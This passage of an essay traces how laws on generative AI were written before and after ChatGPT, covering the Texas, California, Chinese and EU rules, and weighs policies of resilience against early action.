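The pattern of missed forecasts also depends on the starting date. Most misses since 2021 underestimated progress, but a record that starts in 1965 includes large errors in both directions. That year, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The recent misses are better evidence about large language models because they concern the same technology and were scored against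 a rule fixed in advance. Simon's miss is a useful warning about predicted dates for AGI, which are also forecasts about the whole of human work.

Forecasts from Anthropic's survey will soon join those already scored. Anthropic's staff and the American public gave sharply different answers about whether AI will carry out a scientific study by itself by 2027. One group will be proved badly wrong within about a year, provided people can agree on what counts as a study.

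## Laws and policies written before and after the boom

A legislature that misjudges AI may be stuck with the resulting law for decades, whereas a forecaster can revise a prediction the next month. But if the legislature waits until it is sure, millions of people may already depend on the product. Legal texts are good evidence of what was sudden about generative AI, because each has a date and shows what a government had noticed by then.

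### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his main example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the effects, but too much else depends on the car for anyone to change it quickly.

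Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't tell how much to buy. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but its consequences were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. By this reasoning, the age of generative AI's methods matters to a legislator only if it made the effects easier to foresee.

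*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a new technology can carry an old risk. A new industrial process may release a pollutant that chemists already understand, in which case regulators need to know more about the pollutant than the process. Control still tends to come late, as it did with car exhaust, but it catches up. According to the article, control is likely to be harder when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, or when the harm depends on how people react. Fake videos of real people are close to the easier kind of risk, since fraud and defamation are old problems, while a general-purpose chatbot is a very clear case of the harder kind.

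Many lawyers hold that law always lags behind technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* describes technology as speeding up while legislatures and courts, if anything, slow down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rushing to govern new things is the greater danger, because the resulting laws may be less durable and less general than older ones. The legal scholar Bennett Moses doubts that clever drafting can solve the problem, since wording that treats current technologies alike may still work badly for future ones.

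Whether law lags behind a technology depends on whether the lag is measured from the technology's invention or from its mass use. Laws almost always come after the invention of what they regulate, but several governments acted early on generative AI relative to its mass use.

### Texas and California in 2019

According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), the word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted pornographic videos on Reddit in late 2017 with the faces of famous women swapped in. Less than two years later, two American states had deepfake laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. It passed the Texas Senate 31 to 0 and the House 141 to 3, and took effect on 1 September 2019. In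 the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), the sponsor states that the ability to use machine learning "has become available to the masses", much as people wrote about ChatGPT more than three years later.

An earlier version of the Texas bill defined a deepfake as a video "created with artificial intelligence". The final law omits those words, so it covers deceptive videos however they were made.

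California followed in October. The Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019) explains that easily downloaded deepfake software was the immediate reason for the bill, though the bill applies to any manipulated recording that a reasonable person would take for real. The law bans knowingly or recklessly distributing such a recording of a candidate within 60 days of an election with intent to harm the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, unless a label discloses the manipulation.

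The bill replaced a 1998 California law on doctored campaign photographs. That law was prompted by a 1997 brochure in which a candidate for the Illinois legislature had put his own face on someone else's body, so that he seemed to have attended a bill signing. People had therefore worried about fake images for more than 20 years by 2019, but the old law covered only putting one person's image into a picture of another. It did not cover faked voices or speeches, and the legislature had never updated it.

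Civil liberties groups objected that federal law would stop the new law from applying to posts on social media, where voters were most likely to see a deepfake. *Assembly Bill No. 730* (LegiScan, 2019) was also set to expire on 1 January 2023, when the 1998 rule would return. Collingridge would probably have approved of the expiry date, since it makes a mistaken law easier to correct. The legislature later extended the law to 2027. A companion law on deepfake pornography had no expiry date (DWT, 2019), perhaps because legislators did not have to forecast a harm that already existed.

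These laws show that legislators in Texas and California recognised early that generative models could fake recordings, but were much less successful at predicting what people would do with the technology. None of the laws deals with machine-written text. Legislators may also have been wrong to expect harm to elections. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count election manipulation among the AI risks that many people thought imminent but that had not materialised by September 2025. The laws might deserve a little credit for this, but two state laws with limited reach cannot explain much of what happened worldwide. AI companions, and the delusions that some people developed while using chatbots, took most observers by surprise.

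### China's rules and the word "dialogue"

China's government had gone further by the time ChatGPT came out. Sheehan traces its rules on synthetic media to February 2019, when an internet user called Face Change Bro put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. Two months later, a committee of the legislature proposed that the civil code ban such fabrications. That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. In November, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules requiring conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao, and describes their scope and requirements as vague.

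The next attempt was much broader. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) translates the draft that the regulator published on 28 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. The draft defined "deep synthesis" as the use of algorithms to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual settings. Its examples included "question-and-answer dialogues", and it required services for "smart dialogue" that imitate a person to label their output.

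The Cyberspace Administration of China adopted the final text of its *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) at a meeting on 3 November. The regulator and two ministries signed the rules on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulator's web page with the text is dated 11 December, after ChatGPT's release, but the January draft already covered chatbots, so they were not a last-minute addition.

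The final rules, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), required companies to verify users' identities, review what users typed and what the system produced, and register services that could sway public opinion. They took effect on 10 January 2023, so a Chinese company that launched a rival to ChatGPT that month would already have had rules to follow.

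It's quite possible that Chinese law covered chatbots in 2022 partly because a company had tried to make the technology sound less alarming, and not only because of foresight. Until 2020, Chinese officials had mostly worried about deepfakes, especially swapped faces. In May of that year, the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report that proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name. To show how useful the technology could be, the report described many kinds of machine-made content besides fake videos. The regulator then adopted both the name and the wide definition. Sheehan doesn't know whether the report caused this, and the regulator may have wanted broad rules anyway.

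The rules that followed ChatGPT came quickly. According to TAGAlliances (2023), the regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the launch, and final measures that seemed softer and friendlier to business on 10 July. The deep synthesis rules had taken ten months from draft to signature.

*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) relies a good deal on the earlier rules. It refers providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labeling and, for registration, to the rules on recommendation algorithms that the regulator signed in 2021. Most of its additions concern how companies make a model. Companies must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, work to improve the data's accuracy and diversity, and train the people who label it. Providers must also prevent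 minors from becoming over-reliant on the service or addicted to it, a risk the 2022 rules did not specifically address.

A Carnegie Endowment overview (2023), written between the draft and the final measures, describes control of information as a central goal of all three sets of rules. ChatGPT did not change that goal, but it probably sped up rulemaking and shifted officials' attention from the systems' output to their training. Officials could also move faster in 2023 because they already had a registry, a labelling rule and a set of definitions.

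### The drafts of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched, though the Act is the most common example of a law that ChatGPT supposedly caused. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and left most others almost unregulated. It also required chatbots to disclose that they were machines and deepfakes to be labelled.

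A system like GPT-3 fits this scheme badly because it has no particular purpose. If a small firm built a recruitment tool on such a model, the firm would have to meet the duties for a high-risk system, although only the model's developer would know how it had been trained and be able to change it. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, took up this problem in successive drafts. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and each presidency circulated its own.

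| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia's presidency | Names it and exempts it, unless someone gives it a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | Draft by France's presidency | High-risk duties for systems that could serve high-risk uses |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Similar duties, with details left to the Commission |
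| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
| June 2024 | Final Act | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

ChatGPT cannot be the reason general-purpose AI entered the Act. A year before the Council adopted its position, the Slovenian draft had already listed question answering and the generation of audio and video among the functions of general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's launch, but the document is dated 25 November 2022, before the launch. By coincidence, the Chinese agencies signed their rules on the same date.

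The boom more plausibly explains the final form of the rules. The Council's 2022 text covered systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and left the Commission to decide how the duties would apply. The final Act puts duties directly on the developers of models, however the models are used. Developers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act also adds a category that the Council's text lacked, for models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's training took.

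Dates can rule out a cause, but they can't prove that ChatGPT led to tougher rules. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, while Parliament was still working on its position, and might have had the same effect even if ChatGPT had flopped. The boom also produced resistance from France, Germany and Italy, which by then had promising AI companies of their own to protect. In November 2023 they opposed binding rules on foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. Negotiators settled the matter that December. ChatGPT most likely turned a technical dispute about who should bear the duties into a fight over the models themselves, and made both sides more determined.

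The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It took more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement. Even at the slowest rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double nearly ten times in that period. The Act was proposed early, before ChatGPT brought generative AI into mass use, but enforcement of these duties came late, almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

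### Three kinds of speed and the policies that suit them

If public use is what arrived suddenly, applying existing laws is the quickest response. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there until it had added privacy notices and an age check about four weeks later. The authority used a 2016 EU law with no rules about chatbots, and it acted within four months of ChatGPT's launch, more than three years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against OpenAI. This is strong evidence for the view in *Law Proofing the Future*. Schools, courts and hospitals also need help to adapt when everyone gets a new tool in the same week, and guidance and money may do more for them than a new statute.

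Existing law is less useful against a sudden gain in ability because it mostly acts after somebody has been harmed. If a new model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, a government would want to know before the release, which favours testing models in advance. Such testing also suits the way companies work, since they often see capability rise through several unreleased models while the public sees no change.

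In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that it amounts to one in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

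The framework addresses the concern of people who fear jumps in ability, but 30 days is a short time to measure abilities that specialists struggle to measure, as METR's widely differing results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The government has also refused to release information about how the framework operates, as The Information reported in November, so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass. Testing before release also does not cover a model that a company uses only in-house. China's 2023 measures explicitly exempt technology that a company has not offered to the public. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it is debatable how far this exemption covers a model in heavy internal use.

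On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI may soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, with commitments on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

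This principle is again a response to worry about a sudden gain in ability, but it doesn't depend on any date or rate of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, also think that many of the limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system. They could accept the principle as easily as people who expect a crisis in 2028. It is therefore a good basis for an agreement, but it gives governments little guidance on how to act, because they would still have to decide which decisions a human must make and who checks. For example, requiring an official to approve each step would be useless if the official approved a thousand steps an hour.

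If AI's effects spread slowly, governments have time to observe them and adjust their policies. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy recommendations on this third case.

### Resilience or early action

They reason that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, and that a long series of decisions by firms, professions and officials comes between a better model and its effects. Each decision gives society a chance to intervene. They also think the social effects of a powerful technology are largely unpredictable, as the surprise over AI companions suggests, so a government that tries to prevent specific disasters will probably prepare for the wrong ones. They therefore recommend resilience, a general ability to cope with unforeseen shocks. It includes a free press, fair labour markets, early-warning systems for new AI abilities, and more research on risks.

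In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, arguing that it makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". The slides do not explain why, but one possible reason is that banks and hospitals that have faced moderately capable hacking tools for years have had reason to fix their defences. If governments had restricted those tools, the first leak would expose everyone to a strong version at once.

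In a June 2026 review in Jotwell, the law professor Paul Ohm argues that, on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a law to prevent catastrophes caused by superintelligence would be premature because it would aim at the wrong targets. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it made sense to think about an industrial world but not to try to predict electricity. Ohm points out that their argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. He is largely persuaded, and thinks people who consider AI unlike any earlier technology should have to prove it. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor put too much faith in resilience and give too little attention to power. In his view, the few investors who profit from AI have the motive and the means to stop society from adapting in ways that would cost them money.

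The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call AI catastrophe a "speculative" risk and give it less weight in policy, because being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. It thinks they repeat the mistake of the "base-raters" in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The economist Tyler Cowen used that name on 3 March 2020 for people who said that very bad outcomes are rare and that forecasts of a global disaster needed unproven assumptions. He contrasted them with the "growthers", who looked at the doubling of cases and expected such a disaster.

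Rapid doubling is a reason to act early. If cases double every three days and a measure takes three weeks to organise, there will be 128 times as many cases when it starts as when officials decided on it. Even a competent government will act too late if it waits until the harm is obvious.

The project argues that the pandemic is not an unfairly convenient example, despite scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, because the project asks only for expert judgement, a weighing of risks and benefits, and common sense. A bigger problem with the comparison is that epidemiologists in March 2020 knew how viruses spread and which measures would slow them down. The project's other examples, which include antibiotic resistance, public debt and the housing shortage, are also problems whose causes people understood long before they acted. These examples show the harm of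 ignoring knowledge, but Collingridge's dilemma is about lacking it, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is closer.

Whether the harm can be undone matters at least as much. Control usually lags behind a technology and then catches up, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts as a success only if the harm is still reversible by then. Regulation of car exhaust could start late because engineers could make the next generation of cars cleaner. If AI harms are mostly of that sort, resilience is the better policy and early bans would waste effort. But if humans lost control of AI, they might be unable to regain it, and then even a modest probability of that loss justifies acting on poor information. The history of generative AI can't settle which policy is right, because no earlier model was capable enough to do that kind of damage.

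In mid-2025 the project guessed that it was about 75% allied with Narayanan and Kapoor. Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting, and international cooperation. These policies also produce information and are fairly easy to repeal, so a government can adopt them without knowing whether AI will advance smoothly or in leaps.

### Whether a long history was a warning

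One could object that the earlier history was of no use to policymakers. Even researchers paid little attention to diffusion models until 2020. If they couldn't tell which method would succeed, legislators such as those in the Texas Senate couldn't have known either.

Most deepfakes in 2019 were made with methods other than the diffusion models that took over a few years later. The Texas law's definition covers both because it describes what the viewer sees. China's drafters guessed at the methods, giving deep learning and virtual reality as the leading examples of deep synthesis. Virtual reality had almost nothing to do with the boom that followed, but the mistake was harmless because the list was open-ended and the rules applied to the content.

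The objection is stronger against rules that depend on how a technology works. The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that an AI system has a specific purpose. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described 11 months earlier, showed otherwise, but that warning was recent and easy to miss. The Slovenian presidency responded to the problem seven months after the proposal. Warnings of this kind came one to three years before ChatGPT. Legislators could not have acted on Markov's study of vowels, Shannon's text samples, or the transformer in 2017, when it was presented as a better method of machine translation.

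The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations rests on a similar assumption, that dangerous abilities need enormous training runs, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023. If methods keep improving at the average rate Ho's group estimated, a developer could match the performance of a model at the threshold with a tenth of the compute after a little over two years. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, provided it finds out in time what the model can do.
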